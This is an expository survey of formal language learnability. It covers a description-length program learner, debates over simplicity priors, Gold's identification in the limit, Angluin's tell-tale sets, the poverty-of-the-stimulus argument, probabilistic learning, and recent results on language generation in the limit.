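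The learner received positive examples from 74 languages, in samples of 1 to 100,000 strings, and a random search ran for between a minute and seven days. For most of the languages, only the data, the alphabet and the running time differed. The learner succeeded on regular languages such as (ab)ⁿ, on context-free ones such as aⁿbⁿ and balanced brackets, and on context-sensitive ones such as aⁿbⁿcⁿ and the copy language. It often needed fewer than ten strings, though it needed a few hundred for a small English-like grammar. For aⁿbⁿcⁿ, its score was nearly perfect after about ten strings, while a learner that only memorised strings needed around 100,000 to do as well.

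For aⁿbⁿ, the learner found a program that writes an a, either calls itself to fill the middle or leaves the middle empty, and then writes a b. This is the rule S → aSb | ab, with a coin flip to choose between the two options. The infinite language a, aa, aaa, … was also easier to learn than the finite language containing only those three strings, because its program is shorter.

How hard a language was to learn did not follow its place in the hierarchy. The learner only approximated a finite automaton for English auxiliary verbs ("may have been being given"), although that language is regular. It also had trouble with the language of strings that contain equally many a's, b's and c's in any order, which is awkward to express with the learner's operations.

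Kodner, Caplan and Yang (2022) objected in *Another model not for the learning of language* that the scoring used only the 25 most probable strings, so a grammar could be badly wrong about everything else and still pass. They showed that a trigram model, which looks only at short runs of neighbouring symbols, scored well on several of the languages. Piantadosi and Yang (2022) replied in *Reply to Kodner et al* that those languages were all finite-state and that the trigram model fails on the other languages under the same scoring.

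The reply addresses the trigram model but not the limit of 25 strings. For aⁿbⁿ, the 25 most probable strings are those from n = 1 to n = 25, and a finite automaton with 51 states and a rejecting state accepts exactly these. The score therefore can't show that the learner went beyond the regular level. The program itself is better evidence, because anyone can read it and see that it has no cap on n.

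Yang and Piantadosi built in recursion and an operation that inserts one string into the middle of another. *Do Humans Use Push‐Down Stacks When Learning or Producing Center‐Embedded Sequences?* (2025) singles out this operation because it makes the learner's lists unlike either stacks or queues. Insertion is very convenient for nested patterns, since inserting ab into the middle of ab gives aabb. But the learner's program for aⁿbⁿ needed only recursion and joining, not insertion.

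Yang and Piantadosi also reject the idea that an infinite set of hypotheses is a lot to build in. They compare it to Borges's library of every possible book, which can be described in a few words, although describing a typical book in it takes a whole book. This is a good answer about the size of the set. The choice of operations is a separate matter, because it determines which programs are short and therefore which ones the learner tries first.

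### The objection that simplicity depends on the language

The main objection to all of these methods is that simplicity depends on the description language. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) explains this with Nelson Goodman's word "grue", which applies to things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. All emeralds observed so far have been both green and grue. "Green" seems simpler only to someone whose language doesn't have "grue" as a basic word. Similarly, endless zeros may have a shorter program than ten zeros followed by endless ones on one universal machine, and a longer one on another. A description language could have a single sign for "aⁿbⁿ up to 100", and a learner using it would prefer that finite language to the grammar for all aⁿbⁿ. The preference for the grammar would then come from whoever chose the description language.

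The usual reply is the invariance theorem. Any universal language can translate any other with an interpreter of fixed length, so the shortest descriptions in two languages differ by at most a constant, which stops mattering with enough data. Chater and Vitányi estimate that several common grammar formalisms take a few hundred or at most a few thousand bits to define, so the choice among them makes a fairly small difference. But the constant has no limit if the languages can be deliberately odd. Sterkenburg points out that for any particular sequence, one can choose two machines that make the difference as large as one likes. The theorem therefore helps little when the learner has only a hundred strings.

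Solomonoff predictors based on different machines converge on the same predictions with probability 1. But these predictors are not computable, and Neth argues that replacing them with computable approximations loses the guarantee of convergence. By Putnam's argument, each computable approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations may rule out different sequences, and may then disagree forever even with the same data.

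*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on one reference machine and translate their preferred languages into it, after which the exact choice of machine matters little. People would then share a measure of simplicity, but their agreement wouldn't justify it, since a community of grue-speakers could also agree on a machine. Averaging over many machines doesn't avoid the choice either. According to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), mixtures over all universal machines give the same class of predictors as single machines, so choosing the weights amounts to choosing a machine.

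The objection shows that simplicity is not a neutral way to choose. Sterkenburg concludes that every method anyone can run has some restrictive bias, and that asking which situations a bias suits is more useful than looking for a universal one. But the objection applies equally to the finite-record argument. A learner that always prefers a finite automaton, however many states it needs, also has a bias that the data didn't supply. After the hundred strings, this learner predicts that a¹⁰¹b¹⁰¹ is outside the language, while the learner with the grammar predicts that it is inside. The record supports neither prediction without a bias, so the third premise gives no special reason to stay at the regular level.

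## Gold's identification in the limit

After seeing a hundred strings of the form aⁿbⁿ, a learner still can't be sure whether a¹⁰¹b¹⁰¹ belongs to the language, but the next string might settle it. In 1967 E. Mark Gold studied learners whose data never run out and asked which classes of languages they can eventually get right. His paper *Language Identification in the Limit* gives an answer for each level of the Chomsky hierarchy. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) recounts that Gold wanted an exact definition of what it means to speak a language, so that theorists could study how a machine might do it.

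### The model

Someone picks a target language L from a class C. The learner knows C but not L. It receives an endless sequence of data about L, one item at a time, and after each item it guesses a description of a language, which can be an automaton, a grammar or a program.

The data come as an infinite sequence, either a text or an informant. A text contains every string of L at least once and no other strings, in any order and possibly with repeats. An informant presents all the strings over the alphabet, each labelled as in L or not in L. *Learning from Informant* (2018) likens learning from an informant to supervised machine learning, where a program trains on labelled examples.

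Let M(s₁, …, sₙ) be the learner's guess after n items. The learner identifies L in the limit from text if, for every text s₁, s₂, … for L, there is a number N and a correct description d of L such that M(s₁, …, sₙ) = d for all n > N. Identification from an informant has the same definition, with "informant" in place of "text". A learner identifies a class C if it identifies every language in C, and C is identifiable if some learner identifies it.

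The definition requires a single learner that can identify every language in the class. Identifying one language alone would be trivial, because a learner could ignore the data and always guess that language. The learner must also succeed on every text, including the most unhelpful one. However, Gold put no limit on the learner's time or memory and required only that a computer program could carry out its method.

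The class of all finite languages is identifiable from text. The learner guesses that the language consists of exactly the strings it has seen so far. Once every string in the language has appeared, the guess is right and never changes again. This learner never generalises, so it cannot identify an infinite language, because that requires settling on a final guess after seeing only finitely many of the language's strings.

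### Success without certainty

Nobody tells the learner when it has succeeded. Shafer (2021) illustrates this with a game in which a teacher reveals the numbers 6, 18, 60, 14 and 1002, and the learner guesses which set they come from. The learner guesses {6} after the first number, the multiples of 6 after each of the next two, and the even numbers after each of the last two. The last guess may be final, but the next number could be 7, which would rule it out.

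The learner for finite languages is in the same position. If the target is {ab, aabb}, its guess is right as soon as both strings have appeared, but no amount of repetition proves that a third string won't appear. According to Lange and colleagues, it is in general undecidable whether a learner has reached its final guess.

Moore's theorem rules out certainty about a hidden machine when nothing limits its number of states. Gold's criterion avoids this obstacle because it doesn't require certainty. Of the two machines that gave the same answers on all strings of up to three symbols, one accepts strings with an even number of 1s, and the other accepts strings with either no 1s or exactly two. A learner can identify both languages from text by guessing the second until a string with four or more 1s appears, then switching permanently to the first. If the target is the second language, the learner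 is right from the start but can never be sure.

If the target is the first language, the text may begin with a million strings with at most two 1s each, so the switch can come arbitrarily late. Johnson (2004) points out in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* that this happens with any two languages that share a string. The first n items of a text can all come from the overlap, so no fixed number of examples is enough.

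### A class that no learner identifies from text

Gold's best-known theorem is that no learner can identify from text a class that contains every finite language and at least one infinite language. Such a class is usually called superfinite.

A small class is enough to see why. Let a* be the language of all strings of a's, including the empty string ε, and let the class contain a* and all its finite subsets. Every language in it is regular. Suppose a learner M identifies all the finite ones. An adversary who can watch M's guesses then builds a text in stages:

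1. Present ε again and again until M guesses {ε}. This has to happen, because ε, ε, ε, … is a text for {ε}.
2. Present a again and again until M guesses {ε, a}. This also has to happen, because everything so far, followed by an endless run of a, is a text for {ε, a}.
3. Present aa until M guesses {ε, a, aa}, and carry on in the same way with aaa, aaaa and so on.

Each stage ends after finitely many steps, so the adversary completes every stage. The whole sequence contains every string of a's and nothing else, so it is a text for a*. On this text M guesses {ε}, {ε, a}, {ε, a, aa} and so on forever, so it never settles on one language and doesn't identify a*. The same construction works for any other infinite language, with its strings in place of ε, a, aa and so on.

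The learner that guesses exactly what it has seen changes its guess at each new string. Another learner might guess a* once it has seen ten different strings. The adversary then stays at the tenth stage forever, presenting a⁹ repeatedly while the learner keeps guessing a*. This sequence is a text for a finite language with ten strings, so the learner is wrong about that language.

A subtler learner could count silence as evidence. It guesses a* but falls back on the finite set of strings it has seen if 1,000 examples go by without a new one. The adversary repeats the latest string until the learner falls back, then presents a new string, which makes it guess a* again, and does this forever. The description-length learner from the previous section has the same weakness. Enough repetitions of a¹⁰⁰b¹⁰⁰ make it give up the grammar for the finite automaton, and a¹⁰¹b¹⁰¹ would bring it back. (Chater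 and Vitányi's positive result survives because their strings come from a probability distribution and not from an adversary who reacts to the learner.)

Johnson stresses that the theorem covers every learner, whatever its biases, strategies or memory. The proof doesn't even assume that M is computable.

A second proof starts from a learner that does identify a*. Shafer, following work by Lenore and Manuel Blum, shows that this learner must have a locking sequence, which is a finite sequence of strings from a* after which no further strings from a* can change the learner's guess. Without one, an adversary could always find more strings from a* that change the guess. The adversary could then add the strings of a* one at a time between these changes, producing a text for a* on which the learner never settles.

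Suppose a text consists of the locking sequence followed by its first string repeated forever. This is a text for a finite language, but the learner keeps guessing a*. The same happens with every finite subset of a* that includes the strings of the locking sequence, so a learner that identifies a* fails to identify infinitely many finite languages.

Johnson shows that the argument requires a weaker condition than a superfinite class. The class only has to contain an infinite chain of languages, each a proper subset of the next, and the union of those languages. The complexity of the individual languages doesn't matter, and Johnson criticises writers who took the theorem to be about the complexity of grammatical rules. If no two languages in a class share a string, the class is easy to identify however complicated the languages are, because the first example determines which language it is.

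### Labelled examples and identification by enumeration

With an informant, a simple method works for many classes of languages. The learner lists all the languages in the class and always guesses the first one that agrees with every label so far. Gold called this identification by enumeration.

Suppose the list begins with these four languages:

1. all strings of a's and b's
2. one or more a's followed by one or more b's
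3. only ab and aabb
4. aⁿbⁿ for every n from 1 up

The informant first labels ab as "in", which fits all four languages, so the learner guesses the first. The informant then labels ba as "out", which rules out the first language, so the learner moves to the second. The label "in" for aabb changes nothing. The label "out" for aab makes the learner move to the third language, and the label "in" for aaabbb makes it move to the fourth. If the target is aⁿbⁿ, no label contradicts this guess.

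In the general case, let the target first occur at position k in the list. Each of the k − 1 languages before it differs from the target on at least one string. The informant eventually labels that string, which rules the language out permanently. All the earlier languages are therefore ruled out after finitely many labels. Since the target is never ruled out, the learner settles on position k after at most k − 1 changes of mind.

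At every moment, infinitely many finite languages fit all the labels so far, and a finite automaton can recognise each of them. But only finitely many of them come before aⁿbⁿ in the list, and the informant's labels eventually rule out every one of those. The learner settles on aⁿbⁿ, which is above the regular level, though its record never rules out all finite automata. The fourth premise of the finite-record argument, that a learner acquires only what its record gives it ground to choose, is therefore false if "ground" means a record that no finite automaton fits.

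The order of the list is the learner's inductive bias. A learner's answer from a fixed record depends on this bias, but its eventual success with an informant does not. A learner whose description language has a single symbol for "aⁿbⁿ up to 100" may guess that language first, but it drops the guess once it learns that a¹⁰¹b¹⁰¹ is in the target. Any order works if the list contains the target, though a bad order may put an enormous number of wrong guesses first.

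The same method fails with text, because a string in a text can show that a guess is too small but never that it is too large. Wherever a* appears in a list, infinitely many of its finite subsets come after it. If the target is one of these, every string in the text also fits a*, so the learner never moves past a* to the target.

### Which classes can be listed

To use enumeration, a learner needs a program that takes a position i and a string w and always determines whether w belongs to the i-th language. For the regular languages, the program lists all deterministic finite automata and runs the i-th one on w.

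The context-sensitive languages also have such a program. The rules of a context-sensitive grammar never shorten a string, so a derivation of a string with n symbols contains only strings with at most n symbols. There are finitely many of these, so the program can search them all before it outputs "no". Any context-free grammar can also be rewritten so that its rules never shorten a string, except for a special rule for the empty string. The search may take a very long time, but Gold's model doesn't limit computation time.

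The method also works for the primitive recursive languages, which include all the context-sensitive languages and many others. A language is primitive recursive if a program can decide it using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before each loop starts. Such programs always halt, and a computer can recognize them from their text, so it can list them all.

The decidable (or recursive) languages cannot be listed in this way. Suppose there were a list L₁, L₂, … of all of them, with a program that decides membership in each. Number all the strings w₁, w₂, … and let D contain wᵢ exactly when Lᵢ does not. Then D is decidable, but it differs from every language in the list.

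This rules out only enumeration, but Gold's result, as Johnson reports it, is that no other method works either. One proof again uses an adversary, who this time presents w₁, w₂, … in order and chooses their labels. Suppose a computable learner M identifies all the finite languages and all the languages that leave out only finitely many strings. Let g be M's guess after the adversary has fixed finitely many labels. The target would be finite if all the remaining labels were "out", and would leave out only finitely many strings if they were all "in". These two languages differ, so g can describe at most one of them, and M's guess must change along at least one of the two continuations.

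The adversary simulates M on both continuations, adding one label at a time, until M's guess changes on one of them. It fixes the labels that led to the change and repeats the process from there, so M's guess changes infinitely often on the resulting language. This language is decidable, because any string's label can be found by running the construction until it reaches that string. M therefore fails to identify some decidable language.

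The proof resembles Putnam's argument that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. It also implies that no computable learner can identify every computable function from its inputs and outputs, because an informant is a table of inputs and outputs for a function whose only values are "in" and "out".

This failure has a different cause from the failure with text. The labels determine the target, and there are only countably many decidable languages, so a learner that could consult an uncomputable list of them would succeed by enumeration. A computable learner fails because it has no way to compute the answer. With text, even an uncomputable learner fails, and *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) accordingly describes identifying all regular languages from text as information-theoretically impossible.

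### The results by level

The table shows Gold's results, largely as Johnson sets them out, for a learner that has to be computable.

| Class | Identifiable from text? | Identifiable from an informant? |
|---|---|---|
| All finite languages | Yes | Yes |
| All finite languages and one infinite regular language | No | Yes |
| Regular (type 3) | No | Yes |
| Context-free (type 2) | No | Yes |
| Context-sensitive (type 1) | No | Yes |
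| Primitive recursive | No | Yes |
| Decidable | No | No |
| Recursively enumerable (type 0) | No | No |

Buttery (2018), in *Formal Models of Language*, notes that every class in the Chomsky hierarchy contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language. By Gold's theorem, therefore, none of the four classes can be learned from text. With an informant, the regular, context-free and context-sensitive languages can be learned. The boundary of learnability with an informant lies between the primitive recursive and the decidable languages, neither of which has its own grammar type.

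Neither column changes between the regular level and the context-free level, where a machine first needs a stack. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, call the results on identification in the limit "largely negative". That is fair for text, the setting they discuss, but with labeled examples the results are positive for three of Chomsky's four levels.

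Most of the negative results for text hold even if a computer program must generate the text, which rules out an adversary with unlimited powers. Gold found one exception. If the program is primitive recursive, and the learner may answer with a program that lists the strings of the language but need not decide membership, then even the class of all recursively enumerable languages is identifiable.

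This works because the learner can treat the text as the thing to be learned. It goes through the list of primitive recursive programs and guesses the first one whose output matches the text so far, in the same order. A wrong program eventually produces a string that differs from the one in the text, so enumeration works as it does with labels. The program that remains lists exactly the strings of the target language. Johnson sees no interesting psychological interpretation of this result, and speakers do not usually produce their sentences in an order fixed by a simple program.

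### Angluin's tell-tale sets

Gold's theorem shows that superfinite classes are too rich for text, but not exactly which smaller classes are identifiable. Dana Angluin answered this in 1980. A tell-tale for a language L in a class C is a finite set T of strings from L such that

no language L′ in C satisfies T ⊆ L′ ⊊ L.

A tell-tale for a language L is a finite subset T of L such that no language in the class contains all of T and is a proper subset of L. Once the strings in T have appeared, the learner can guess L without risking that the target is a proper subset of L. Angluin proved that a class is identifiable from text only if every language in it has a tell-tale.

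One identifiable class consists of the languages that each contain every string of a's except one. Shafer uses the same example with numbers. None of these languages is a subset of another, so any finite set of strings from one of them is a tell-tale for it. The learner can identify the language by always guessing that the missing string is the shortest one it hasn't seen. If the missing string is a⁷, all the shorter strings eventually appear, and the guess is right from then on.

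If a* is added to the class, it has no tell-tale. Every finite set of strings from a* is contained in a language in the class that is missing some other string and is therefore a proper subset of a*. By Angluin's theorem, the enlarged class is not identifiable. Gold's theorem does not apply here because every language in the class is infinite.

Tell-tales are necessary because of locking sequences. A learner that identifies L has a locking sequence for L. Suppose some language L′ in the class were a proper subset of L and contained all the strings in that sequence. The locking sequence followed by a text for L′ is itself a text for L′, but the learner would keep guessing L and so fail to identify L′. The strings in the locking sequence must therefore form a tell-tale for L.

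In the other direction, a learner can use tell-tales to repair the enumeration method. It guesses the first language in the list that contains every string seen so far and whose tell-tale has appeared in full. The learner can't keep guessing a wrong language that comes before the target in the list. If that language's tell-tale includes a string outside the target, the tell-tale never appears in full, so the learner never guesses the language. If the whole tell-tale lies inside the target, the target can't be a proper subset of the wrong language. The target therefore contains a string that the wrong language lacks, and the learner rules out the wrong language when that string appears in the text.

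For a computable learner, the tell-tales must exist and a program must be able to list the strings of each one, though the learner doesn't have to know when a list is complete. The learner works with the part listed so far, so it may guess too large a language. It can withdraw this guess when the program lists another tell-tale string that hasn't appeared in the text, even though no string in the text contradicts the guess. Lange and colleagues report that some identifiable classes can be learned only by learners that sometimes guess too large a language.

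Every class with finitely many languages meets the condition. This fits Gold's result, mentioned in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), that all such classes are identifiable from text. For each language in the class that is a proper subset of L, one picks a string of L that the subset lacks, and these strings together form a tell-tale for L. The finite device that chose between aⁿbⁿ and aⁿb²ⁿ had a class of only two languages.

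The condition also implies that a learner that identifies aⁿbⁿ from text can identify at most finitely many of its capped versions, each of which stops at some largest n. The class of all capped versions is identifiable without the full language, because each capped version is finite and serves as its own tell-tale. But any finite set of strings from the full language also lies in some member of any infinite set of capped versions, so the full language has no tell-tale in a class that contains infinitely many of them. With an informant, a learner can identify the full language and all the capped versions, because the informant labels the first string above the cap "out".

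## What becomes learnable when the goal or the class of languages changes

Gold's theorem is about a learner that must settle on exactly the right language from positive examples alone, whatever order they come in. Linguists and psychologists have long argued over whether children face a task like this. Much more becomes learnable if the examples are random, if the class of languages is chosen differently, or if the learner only has to produce new sentences.

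### The argument that grammar is innate

Children get so little useful correction that their situation resembles learning from text. Since no learner can identify even the regular languages from text, many people concluded that children must be born with knowledge that rules out most grammars. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Generation in the Limit* that people still often use Gold's result to support the "poverty of the stimulus", the view that children cannot learn language from what they hear without strong innate biases.

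Johnson sets out the argument in five steps:

1. If there are no constraints on language acquisition, then either children have negative data (information about which strings are not sentences) or natural languages are unlearnable.
2. If there are such constraints, they must be innate.
3. Children don't have negative data.
4. Natural languages are learnable.
5. So there are innate constraints on language acquisition.

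Johnson objects that "learnable" has to mean different things in steps 1 and 4. Gold's theorem is about whether a class is identifiable, which requires success on every text, however strange, but sets no time limit. We know from children that languages are acquirable, meaning that almost any normal child in almost any normal environment learns the language, or something close enough to it, between the ages of about one and five. Johnson cites an estimate that a child hears about 4,280,000 sentences in that time.

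If "learnable" means acquirable, step 4 is true but Gold's theorem doesn't support step 1. If it means identifiable, the theorem supports step 1, but we have no reason to believe step 4, since every child might well fail to learn the language from some bizarre text. Johnson compares this to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that no accurate calculator can compute every arithmetical truth but causes no trouble for anyone using a calculator.

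Nativists have a good reply to some of their other critics. The philosophers Jesse Prinz and Fiona Cowie proposed ways children might learn without negative evidence from others. Prinz suggested that children could predict what they will hear and treat failed predictions as negative evidence, and Cowie suggested that general preferences, such as one for simpler hypotheses, could be enough. Johnson answers that Gold's theorem already covers learners that do these things. These strategies can help a child retreat from a particular grammar that is too permissive, but they can't make a superfinite class identifiable from every text. So if children succeed, either the languages they can end up with form a narrower class, or their data are easier to learn from than an arbitrary text, or they don't meet Gold's standard of success. The theorem doesn't establish which of these is true, and nothing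 in Gold's model represents innateness, so step 2 needs a separate argument.

### Random examples

In Gold's proof, an adversary repeats a string until the learner draws the wrong conclusion. Random examples make such repetition unlikely. In *A Study of Grammatical Inference*, Horning (1969) studied learners that receive sentences from a probabilistic context-free grammar, in which each rule has a probability. For example, if S → aSb and S → ab each have probability 1/2, the grammar produces aⁿbⁿ with probability 2⁻ⁿ.

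Horning's learner chooses the grammar G with the highest value of P(G) · P(D | G), the same score that Yang and Piantadosi later used for programs. Because P(D | G) is never above 1, the learner can check grammars in order of decreasing prior and stop when the next prior is below the best product it has found, so it only has to check finitely many. The probability that it has found a correct grammar approaches 1 as the sample grows.

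Suppose the only candidates are the grammar above and a version capped at n = 3, which produces ab half the time and aabb and aaabbb a quarter of the time each. The probabilities of ab and aabb are the same under both grammars, but aaabbb is twice as likely under the capped one. If the capped grammar is the true one, about 10 of the first 40 strings are aaabbb. Together they raise the odds for the capped grammar by a factor of about 1,024, enough to overcome a prior preference of 1,000 to 1 for the full grammar. If the full grammar is the true one, one string in eight has n above 3, and the first such string rules out the capped version. The chance that none of the first 40 strings has n above 3 is about half a percent.

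This learner is not guaranteed to succeed on every text. It also needs the data to come from a distribution it has considered, and its search through grammars is very slow. In 2003, *Identification with Probability One of Stochastic Deterministic Linear Languages* still described learning probabilistic context-free grammars as a hard task with no known algorithm, presumably meaning no practical algorithm.

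In 1988 Dana Angluin showed how much learning from random examples depends on what the learner knows about their distribution. If the distribution can be anything, drawing examples at random doesn't make any more classes identifiable. The earlier example of a* and its finite subsets shows why. We can give ε so much of the probability that the learner almost certainly guesses {ε} before it sees anything else. We then give a so much of the remainder that the learner almost certainly guesses {ε, a} before aa turns up, and so on. If the probabilities fall fast enough, the learner keeps guessing finite languages and never settles on a*.

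Angluin also showed that the difficulty disappears if the distribution comes from a known list that a program can compute to any desired accuracy. *Language Learning from Stochastic Input* (Kapur and Bilardi, 1992) requires only a computable lower bound on the probability of each string in each candidate language. With such a bound, the learner can treat a string's absence as evidence that it is not in the language. If a string has a probability of at least 1/1,000 in some candidate language, the chance of not seeing it in 10,000 examples from that language is below 1 in 20,000, so a learner that hasn't seen it can provisionally treat it as labelled "out". The text then works almost like an informant, and a learner can identify any listed family of decidable languages with probability 1.

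Whether children's experience meets such conditions is an empirical question. *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered* (2013) uses a preference for simplicity in place of Horning's grammars. It assumes that a computable process produces the sentences and that the sentences are independent and free of errors. It also does not consider how much computation the search for a grammar takes.

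### Substitutable languages

Another way around Gold's theorem is to choose a class that leaves out some of the finite languages. In *Distributional Learning of Context-Free Languages under Fixed Finite-Semigroup Typing*, Kuriyama builds on the substitutable languages, a class introduced by Alexander Clark and Rémi Eyraud. The context of a piece of a string is everything to its left and right. A language is substitutable if any two non-empty pieces that share one context share all their contexts. For example, if "the cat" and "it" can both come before "slept", each must be able to replace the other everywhere.

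The language {a, aa} is finite but not substitutable. Both a and aa can stand alone, so they share a context. But a can also follow another a, giving aa, while aa cannot, because aaa is not in the language. Since the class of substitutable languages lacks this finite language, Gold's theorem doesn't apply to the class.

The language aⁿcbⁿ, which has a marker c in the middle, is substitutable and context-free but not regular. Suppose the text begins with c and acb:

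1. Both strings stand alone as sentences, so c and acb share a context.
2. In a substitutable language, acb can therefore replace c anywhere.
3. Replacing the c in acb gives aacbb, and replacing it again gives aaacbbb.

The learner can write this as S → aSb | c, so it has a correct grammar after two examples. In general, the learner treats two pieces as interchangeable once it has seen them in the same context. If the target language is substitutable, these substitutions never produce a string outside it. If the language is also context-free, a finite number of examples is enough to show every substitution its grammar needs.

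In Angluin's terms, {c, acb} is a tell-tale for aⁿcbⁿ, since any substitutable language that contains both strings contains all of aⁿcbⁿ. For the same reason, the learner can't learn the language {c, acb} itself, or any other version of aⁿcbⁿ that caps n and has more than one string.

The class does not correspond to any one level of the Chomsky hierarchy. It includes the language of strings with an even number of 1s, because two pieces can replace each other exactly when their numbers of 1s are both even or both odd. But it does not include aⁿbⁿ without the marker, because a and aab can both come before a final b, but only a can come before abb.

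Kuriyama widens the class by sorting strings into a fixed, finite set of types and comparing only pieces of the same type. For example, if the types are "even length" and "odd length", the learner never compares a with aa, so {a, aa} qualifies. For any one sorting, the context-free languages that qualify are identifiable from text. But every regular language qualifies under some sorting, so by Gold's theorem no learner can identify all the qualifying languages from text without knowing the sorting beforehand.

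Even with a known sorting, the examples may have to be very long. Kuriyama describes finite languages whose grammars grow linearly with n but which require an example with 3 · 2ⁿ − 2 symbols, or over three million for n = 20.

### Several guesses at once

A learner could also make k guesses at each step and succeed if, from some point on, at least one of them is always right. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari prove in *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2026) that k guesses are enough exactly when the class of languages can be split into k classes that are each identifiable from text.

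Two guesses are enough to learn the class containing a* and its finite subsets. The learner always guesses both a* and the set of strings it has seen so far. But it never has to choose between them, so it doesn't settle on a single grammar.

No fixed number of guesses is enough for all the regular languages. Finite languages can grow towards b*, and finite unions of b*, ab*, aab* and so on can grow towards a*b*, which adds another layer and requires a third guess. With more symbols, or with markers between blocks, regular languages can have any number of such layers.

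### Generating instead of identifying

Kleinberg and Mullainathan changed the goal in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024). The learner still sees a text, but at each step it outputs a string instead of a guess about the language. It succeeds if, from some point on, every string it outputs belongs to the target and hasn't yet appeared in the text. It gets no feedback on its outputs. All the languages must be infinite, since otherwise the learner could run out of new strings.

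Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation in the limit is possible for every countable collection of infinite languages. Each level of the Chomsky hierarchy is countable, so the theorem covers the infinite languages at all four levels.

A small example shows why generation is easier. Suppose the target contains either all strings or only those of even length. A learner that has seen only even-length strings can't tell which, but it can output another even-length string and be correct either way.

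In longer lists, generating from the first language that fits the text can fail in the same way as identification by enumeration, because the learner may get stuck on a language that is too large. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm therefore looks for smaller languages. A language is critical if it fits the text so far and is contained in every earlier language on the list that also fits. At step t, the learner finds the last critical language among the first t on the list and outputs an unseen string from it.

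Suppose the list begins with these languages:

1. all strings of a's and b's
2. one or more a's followed by one or more b's
3. aⁿbⁿ for every n from 1 up
4. aⁿbⁿ for every even n from 2 up

Suppose the target is the third language and the first four examples all have even n. Each language on the list fits these examples and is contained in the ones before it, so all four are critical. The learner outputs a string from the fourth language, which is valid even though the fourth language isn't the target. When ab appears in the text, it rules out the fourth language.

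The same reasoning works for any list. Let the target be at position z. If an earlier language doesn't contain the whole target, it lacks some string of the target, and the learner rules it out when that string appears in the text. After finitely many steps, every earlier language that still fits the text contains the target, so the target is critical from then on. Any critical language further down the list is contained in the target. So once the learner looks as far as position z, all its outputs are valid, though it never learns what z is.

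The algorithm as described has to check whether one language contains another, which no program can always do for context-free languages. Kleinberg and Mullainathan avoid this problem by comparing the languages on a finite set of strings that grows over time. The learner then needs only a program that decides whether a given string belongs to the i-th language. No such program exists for a list of all the decidable languages. For that class, the theorem guarantees that a suitable rule for generating strings exists, but this method doesn't give a program that follows it.

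A learner can succeed at generation without acquiring a machine more powerful than a finite automaton. Recognising binary palindromes requires a stack, but a learner could output a, aa, aaa and so on forever, skipping those in the text. Every output would be a palindrome, and a finite automaton can recognise this set of strings. No such shortcut exists for aⁿbⁿ, because any finite automaton that accepts infinitely many strings also accepts versions of them with a repeated part, and some of these fall outside aⁿbⁿ.

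### How much of the language the learner covers

The palindrome example also shows that generation can succeed without covering much of the target language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm may generate from smaller and smaller parts of the target, and on some collections its outputs make up a vanishing share of the language. They compare this to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a narrow range of outputs. The invalid strings the algorithm produces early on are more like hallucinations.

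Researchers have since measured how much of the target a valid generator can cover. One measure puts the target's strings in a fixed order and takes the share of the first n that the learner ever outputs, as n grows. Kleinberg and Wei showed that a learner can guarantee a share of at least one half for every countable collection. No learner can guarantee more, because it is not allowed to output strings that have already appeared, and the adversary can present half of the target's strings before the learner outputs them.

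A learner's output can cover a large share of the target language and still leave large gaps. For example, if we remove the numbers from 2ᵏ to 2ᵏ + k for every k, the remaining numbers have density 1, but the gaps grow without limit. Kleinberg and Wei (2026) prove that for some collections, any learner that eventually makes no mistakes must produce almost nothing from arbitrarily large stretches of the target.

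In *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*, Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026) let the learner keep making mistakes forever, as long as their share of its outputs tends to zero. This can greatly increase coverage when the text permanently leaves out most of the target, but guaranteed coverage stays at one half when the text is complete. If the learner may also repeat examples in a fixed share of its outputs, it can cover the whole target, though this is less impressive than it sounds because the text already contains every target string.

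Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang found in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) that some new collections also become generable if the generator may keep making mistakes forever, as long as the mistakes become increasingly rare. These collections are all uncountable, so the result adds nothing for the four levels of the Chomsky hierarchy.

### Learners with little memory

All these learners remember the whole text. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner whose output depends only on the current example. Such a learner can still generate from every countable collection of languages if it may output an infinite set of strings at each step and no string appears infinitely often in the text.

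Coverage falls much more. For a collection of five languages, a learner without memory can guarantee coverage of at most 1/6, and only at infinitely many steps, not at every step. Remembering the most recent examples doesn't help, however many the learner keeps, because the adversary can fill the gaps between informative examples with useless ones. But if the learner can choose which examples to remember, one raises the guarantee to 1/3, two raise it to 1/2, and three raise it to 1.

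A learner that remembers only its last guess can fail to identify the target language even when the collection has only three languages. It can succeed on every finite collection if its final guess may differ from the target on finitely many strings.

### How many examples are enough

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem for countable collections puts no limit on how many examples the learner needs, and the number can depend on both the target and the order of the text. A stronger guarantee would make the number depend only on the target. According to *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024), no learner can guarantee this for every countable collection if it can only check whether particular strings belong to particular languages in the collection.

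For a finite collection of languages, a learner can generate correctly after a fixed number of distinct examples, whatever the target language and the order of the examples. This number depends on how many strings the languages share. Suppose two languages share exactly a million strings, and the text begins with all of them. Any new string then belongs to at most one of the two languages, so the learner has to guess.

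Arenas and colleagues worked out how many examples can be required. For three regular languages over a two-letter alphabet, each with an automaton of at most ten states, their general bound is 2¹⁰⁰⁰. In the worst case, the number actually required grows doubly exponentially with the number of languages.

For context-free languages, no program can compute from the grammars how many examples are enough, even when there are only two grammars. Given any Turing machine, Arenas and colleagues construct two grammars that share only strings recording a complete run of the machine. One grammar checks the odd-numbered steps and the other checks the even-numbered ones. Each step is followed by either of two markers, so a machine that halts after t steps gives 2ᵗ shared strings, and one that never halts gives none. A computable bound on the number of examples would therefore limit how long the machine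 could run before halting, which would solve the halting problem.

Unlike Gold's results, this separates the regular and context-free levels. The separation already appears with deterministic pushdown automata, so nondeterminism isn't the cause.

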